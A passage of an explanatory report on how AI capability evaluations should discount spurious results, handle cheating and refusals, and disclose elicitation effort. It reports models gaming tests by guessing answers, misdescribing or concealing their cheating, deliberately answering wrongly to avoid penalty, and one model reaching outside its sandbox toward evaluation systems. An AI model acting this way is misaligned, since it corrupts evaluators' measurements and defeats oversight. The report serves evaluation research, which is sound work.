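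Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. AISI found that newer models also tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate counts attempts, so it is not comparable with the American figures.

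Asking the model is not a reliable way to detect cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when questioned, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has got into the published results.

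A success can also be spurious when the model has done nothing wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) compared the original and corrected marks for 4,320 runs. A faulty grader had passed 1,244 runs that should have failed, so correcting the marks lowered the overall pass rate from 94% to 65%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points depending on the agent, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not have made the agents' scores comparable.

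The leak may also be in the evaluator's own scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found only after finishing its evaluation that a scaffold supplied with one benchmark included test tasks among its worked examples. It removed the agent from its analysis.

### When to discount a success

METR requires more evidence to discount a success than to excuse a failure, because an evaluator who wanted a low score could dismiss inconvenient successes as spurious. To help evaluators recognise memorised answers, METR's task guides note where a person would normally have to test and correct a program several times. If a model's program works on the first try, the model may have memorised the solution. This evidence weakens as models improve, because a good enough model might write a working program on the first try without having memorised it.

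CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) suggests finding rare cases of cheating by hand and discarding those runs. If cheating is common, a second model can check each run for broken rules and mark violations as failures.

Whether evaluators discard cheating runs or count them as failures can change the result greatly. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted them as failures and 71 hours when it discarded them. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Like a refusal, a cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. Closing the loophole and repeating the task would be more informative than either treatment.

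Correcting a score is even harder when a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would be penalised. Counting such answers as correct would assume that the model knew the right answer to every question. The network asks evaluators to report any awareness a model expresses and discuss how it might affect the results. It also warns that a model may be aware of the test without mentioning it.

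Evaluators can at least remove obvious clues that the model is being tested and run the test again. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose error messages revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Evaluators should be more careful about correcting scores for suspected sandbagging. When METR searched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's transcripts for signs of sandbagging, an automated monitor flagged seven runs, all of them false alarms.

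### Compromises, tried and untried

Evaluators can report both the corrected and the uncorrected score. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, after confirming 14 cases of cheating and finding seven faulty tasks:

| Treatment of cheating | All tasks | Without the seven faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Counted as success | 3 h 48 min | 5 h 15 min |

METR considered even the highest figure far from concerning, so the disagreement about corrections did not affect its decision. Removing the faulty tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models still held. Reporting both scores is less helpful when a threshold lies between them. In that case, the evaluator needs to have chosen in advance which score to base the decision on.

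Outsiders could also classify the failures. METR's guidelines allow a third party to check the classification, but METR did its own review for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That review was still valuable, because an automated monitor had flagged 27 of 385 runs for cheating and almost half of the flags were wrong. Human and automated reviewers can also disagree about the tasks themselves. When OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repairs, its automated pipeline flagged 200 as broken and human reviewers identified 249.

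Blind review would go further by hiding facts that might influence the reviewer. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, used a blind review by experts to check its scoring program, and found that the program had wrongly counted work from an early stage of a task as evidence of a later mistake. No evaluator seems to have published a blind classification of an agent's failures. Hiding the model's identity might be difficult, since one model in AISI's study used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of its messages and addressed its reader as "My dearest friend". Hiding the current score and the safety threshold would be easier, and would remove much of the temptation to choose a convenient label.

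Evaluators can also settle the failure categories before the final test. METR's lists already do part of this, and Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from AISI, CAISI and METR, demonstrate a stricter version for refusals. They read some transcripts, defined four categories from "no refusal" to "critical refusal", and built an automated scanner to apply them. They recommend comparing the scanner's labels with human ones, including on runs where the scanner found nothing. An evaluator could develop such categories on the development set and apply them unchanged to the final runs. Some failures will fit no category, and the evaluator should leave those uncorrected in the main score.

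Testing the repaired agent on fresh tasks comes closest to satisfying both publishers. The evaluator can fix whatever the first test revealed, as METR wants, and still report a score on tasks that had no influence on the repairs. Neither publisher asks for this, and no published capability evaluation seems to have used it. Splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise. An evaluator with 40 held-out tasks could use 20 to find faults and 20 for the final score, but the margin of error at a score of 50% would be about 22 points, compared with 15 points if all 40 went into one test. The second set may also reveal a new fault, and an evaluator with no tasks left must then decide whether to correct it.

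## What an evaluation report must disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers of company reports often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards that nobody tested properly. Suppose a company reports that its model "did not reach the threshold" on a set of server break-in tasks. The sentence would be the same whether the evaluators spent an afternoon on one prompt or three months on scaffolds and fine-tuning, and whether they corrected the score or left the model's refusals in place.

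### What each document asks for

All of the guidance is voluntary, so "required" in this table marks only what evaluators must do to follow the document. "Suggested" covers examples, optional practices and details that evaluators would need to record indirectly.

| Item | METR | NIST AI 800-1 | NIST AI 800-2 | AISI | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | Omitted | Suggested | Required | Omitted | Required |
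| Scaffold and tools | Reasons required if evaluators test only some versions | Suggested, as part of a reproducible method | Required, as a setting | Omitted | Omitted, because agents are out of scope |
| Staff time and compute | Omitted | Suggested for red teams only | Compute limits required for agents | Omitted | Reasoning effort required, staff time omitted |
| Failed attempts at elicitation | Suggested, so that a reviewer can check them | Omitted | – | Required, for internal use | Required |
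| Failure analysis | Required for every imperfect test run | Omitted for capability tests | Transcripts and results for each task suggested | Omitted | Required |
| Known gaps | Required, as warning signs | Suggested | Required, as qualified claims | Omitted | Required |
| Signed judgement of adequacy | Required | Omitted | – | Omitted | Omitted |

The NIST AI 800-2 column is based on comments by the Princeton University researchers and The Box Commons, and a dash means neither mentions the item. The AISI column covers the public post about its protocol.

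None of the documents clearly asks evaluators to report how much staff time they spent eliciting capabilities. The omission is odd in NIST AI 800-1, in which the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells evaluators to account for any difference between their own effort and an attacker's. It suggests recording red team members' expertise, resources, time and access to the model, but doesn't suggest the same for the people who write the prompts and build the scaffold in a capability test. Readers may therefore have nothing to compare with the attacker's effort.

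The reporting guidelines from METR and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have nearly opposite strengths. An evaluator could satisfy METR's rules without stating the prompt or the token limit, but would have to explain every failed run. The network asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, prompt templates, exact code version, and the settings they tried and discarded. It also asks them to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that the logs aren't confused later. But it doesn't ask anyone to judge whether the elicitation was good enough.

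Much of this is record-keeping and may never be published. AISI has researchers report negative results to one another, and the network's evaluators could keep good logs that no outsider sees.

### METR's two declarations

METR has evaluators end their report with two declarations. The first is that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The second is that any safety margin they calculated is sufficient, meaning that their projection will not significantly underestimate what the model can do with more elicitation, scale or time.

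The declaration about elicitation can be read in more than one way. METR explains it as a belief that another team is unlikely to improve the test score significantly. But evaluators who know of no better method may still expect a more experienced team to find one. In a footnote, METR narrows the declaration so that evaluators warrant only that no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement, and don't have to rule out a lucky discovery.

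The strength of a declaration that no known approach would dramatically improve the results depends on whose knowledge counts. If only the evaluators' own knowledge counts, a team that had never heard of fine-tuning could sign it honestly. If the whole field's knowledge counts, the evaluators have to keep up with published methods. They could support this claim by listing the main methods, stating which ones they tried, and explaining why they left out the others. They could also replace "dramatically" with a number, for example by declaring that they know of no method likely to add more than ten percentage points within a month.

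METR would ideally check the declarations afterwards by having another team try to improve the model's performance significantly, and by having someone later compare the agent's actual performance with the projection.

Suppose the evaluators reported 41% on the server tasks, and a second team reaches 60% a month later. If the second team used a method that was already well known, the evaluators' declaration about elicitation was wrong. If the second team invented the method, the declaration may have been right, even though the score was too low. If the second team does not improve on 41%, its result supports the declaration only to the extent that the team was skilled and worked independently.

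A single check is weak evidence of how reliable the signatories are in general. Even if second teams challenged 20 declarations and overturned none, the true share of bad ones could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. No evaluator seems to have published a record of such challenges.

Later performance tests the safety margin better than it tests the evaluators' declaration about elicitation. A ten-point margin was too small for the hypothetical model that rose from 41% to 58% in a year, but the declaration could still have been true, because the tools that raised the score may not have existed when the evaluators signed it. Conversely, a generous margin can be sufficient even if the declaration was false because the evaluators missed an obvious fix. Whoever checks the projection needs access to the same version of the model and to tasks that have stayed private, so the developer and the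 evaluators have to plan for this before the original test ends.

The declarations can therefore assure readers of what the evaluators believed, and they make particular people answerable for it. They can't show that no better method exists or that the evaluators searched hard for one. Readers have to use the rest of the report to judge how hard the evaluators searched.

### Logs that other people can check

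*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, the 2026 guide by Dubois and colleagues, describes how to extract evidence from test logs. NIST says its institute contributed practices from its own research. Researchers first define the purpose of the analysis and organise the logs into a database. They explore the logs by hand and with software, then narrow their general question to signals they can measure, such as a particular tool error. They then build scanners to find those signals, check the scanners and analyse the results statistically.

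Most of the guide's instructions on elicitation are in its first step, where researchers record the context of the test. For an agent, this includes the scoring, temperature, token limit, scaffold, tools, prompts and error messages. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with a test on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Agents attempted 40 challenges ten times each, with reasoning switched on and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They could submit any number of answers and take any number of actions. They ran in a simple loop, with tools for running Bash and Python code and an isolated Linux computer. The prompt stated that the tasks concerned cybersecurity, but not that anyone was evaluating the agents.

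This is a good model for how a report should describe the final setup, and it takes only a few lines. It doesn't cover the search that led to the setup, such as the prompts the researchers rejected.

A statement that evaluators "found few refusals" is of little use unless they also describe how they looked for them. In the example, scores were unexpectedly low, and the researchers found transcripts in which agents declined important steps as "too dangerous". They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few cases. When they read more transcripts, they saw that models refused in many other words, especially across different generations.

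Evaluators should also report which runs they excluded. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs from their database, which is often sensible but can change the score. If an agent succeeds in 100 of 400 runs and 60 of the failures are incomplete, the score is 25% with those runs and 29% without them. If the 60 runs stopped because of a badly chosen time limit, excluding them also removes the best evidence in the logs that the elicitation was poor.

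Dubois and colleagues explain how to analyse logs but don't say which ones to publish. The Princeton University researchers say NIST AI 800-2 treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and they want NIST to call it a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. When they tested customer service agents, they learned from the transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores could not have shown.

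### Plans made before the test

Evaluators can keep complete logs and still choose the most convenient result to report. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, tries to prevent this by having evaluators register their goals, design and project plan before they run the evaluation. They may change the plan later, but they document and justify each deviation. The idea comes partly from medicine, where regulators in most jurisdictions must approve a clinical trial's methods in advance.

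Carro and colleagues complain that the largest developers rarely explain why they chose the tests in their system cards, or whether they ran others and left them out. The same problem arises in elicitation when an evaluator tests five scaffolds and describes only one.

An evaluator using PREP-Eval could leave the final prompts and settings open, as AISI did in 2024, and still register the budget, the methods to try, the rule for stopping and the treatment of failed runs. If the plan included two weeks of fine-tuning and the developer then refused access, the reader would see that the evaluation had departed from the plan. Without a registered plan, the evaluator might never mention fine-tuning.

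Preregistration does not protect against a bad plan. An evaluator who registers one hour of prompting and then does exactly that has no deviation to explain. Carro and colleagues suggest that the protocol could sometimes supply the requirements for an evaluation contract, which would let the customer demand more before the work starts.

### STREAM

STREAM is a standard for how developers report benchmark results in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Three of its questions concern elicitation:

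- Does the report specify the exact version or versions of the model tested?
- Does it specify which safety measures were active, and how the evaluators adapted their elicitation?
- Does it describe the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail?

The question about safety measures addresses the practice of reporting results only for versions with safeguards, which some developers have done. This can make a model look safer than it is, because users may later find a way around the safeguards.

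STREAM includes several other questions that help a reader judge the elicitation. Developers should report the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions, including ablations, in which evaluators remove one component and test again to measure its contribution. They should also state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. Recording disagreement usefully adds to METR's declarations, since a statement from a whole team can hide one member's doubts.

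STREAM's summary checklist has no separate question about staff time or discarded methods. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard is for judging how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is. A developer could therefore do well on the elicitation questions by precisely describing a single weak prompt.

### What disclosure costs

A prompt that gets a model to break into servers is useful to attackers. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, note that evaluation results can help both customers choosing a model and malicious actors. They describe this as a tradeoff between making documentation informative and judicious. NIST intends to submit the finished text to a private-sector committee as a proposal for an international standard.

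Amironesei and Dunietz's draft covers datasets and models but not whole AI systems, and it defines a model as only its architecture and weights. Documentation that follows the draft may therefore omit a scaffold, even where the scaffold accounts for much of the score.

Developers also want to protect commercial secrets, which can include a good scaffold. They can describe what the scaffold does without publishing its code, for example by stating that it condenses the record after a certain number of tokens and keeps a file of notes. Outsiders then can't reproduce the result exactly. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not allow replication when the model, scaffold or test is private.

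Publishing transcripts can ruin a test, because the tasks and often the solutions they contain may end up in the training data of later models. Yet readers need some idea of what the tasks were like. STREAM asks for an example task and response, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests documenting a representative part of each dataset. Evaluators who follow the network's three-way split could take their published examples from the small exploratory set and keep the final test unpublished.

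These drawbacks don't apply equally to everything in a report. Disclosing person-weeks, computing costs, the number of prompts tried and the general kinds of method used would rarely help an attacker and would reveal no test tasks, though a competitor might learn a little. These are among the details the guidance most often omits, although they are some of the easiest to disclose and readers need them to judge a low score.

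### Telling different people different amounts

NIST AI 800-1 provides for tiered disclosure of details too sensitive to publish. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers regularly publish their evaluation methods and results in as much detail as they can without endangering public safety. Developers would share more, where appropriate, with other developers and with companies that build on the model. They might share the most sensitive material only with national security authorities.

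The institute also suggests keeping a summary of who receives which types of information. If developers published it, outsiders would at least know that a fuller account exists and who has seen it. But the draft lists a summary of the evaluations' possible limitations and of errors in earlier disclosures as "for internal use". A developer that kept all of that second summary private would withhold what readers most need to decide how far to trust a score.

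McCaslin and colleagues add a check that the institute's tiers lack. A developer that omits hazardous details from its public report would give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The public would learn almost nothing from a statement that the third party had reviewed the omitted material. It would be much more useful for the third party to state that the prompts were competent and that the evaluators had overlooked no well-known method. The third party also needs the freedom to report that the prompts were poor or that the evaluators had missed such a method.

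### "The model did not reach the threshold"

A full elicitation statement for the invented server evaluation might read as follows:

> We tested the helpful-only version of the model dated 3 March, with its filters switched off, on 40 server tasks that we had not used during elicitation. It succeeded in 82 of 200 runs, or 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 53%. We had set the threshold at 50% before testing. The agent had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file for notes, and could use up to 50 million tokens per run. Three of us spent four weeks and $30,000 of computing on elicitation. We tried 30 prompts, four scaffolds and fine-tuning on eight demonstrations. Only the notes file and a higher token limit clearly helped. We did not try reinforcement learning. Of the 118 failed runs, we classified 22 as spurious, 16 as tradeoffs and 80 as real. The 41% includes no corrections.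 If we had fixed the spurious failures and all 22 runs had then succeeded, the score would have been 52%. Apart from those fixes, we know of no method that would predictably add more than ten points within a month, though one of us expects reinforcement learning might. A state agency with the weights could probably do better than we did, but we have not estimated by how much. We recommend a safety margin of ten points for the next year, which we believe is sufficient for attackers without the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has our prompts and transcripts. All three of us have signed this statement.

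The company's original sentence was accurate, since the 41% score is below the 50% threshold. But the confidence interval includes the threshold, and either the ten-point margin or the 22 repairs could take the score past it. A developer that needed 95% confidence of staying below the threshold could not claim it on this evidence. The evaluators could publish the whole statement without revealing a working prompt or any test task.
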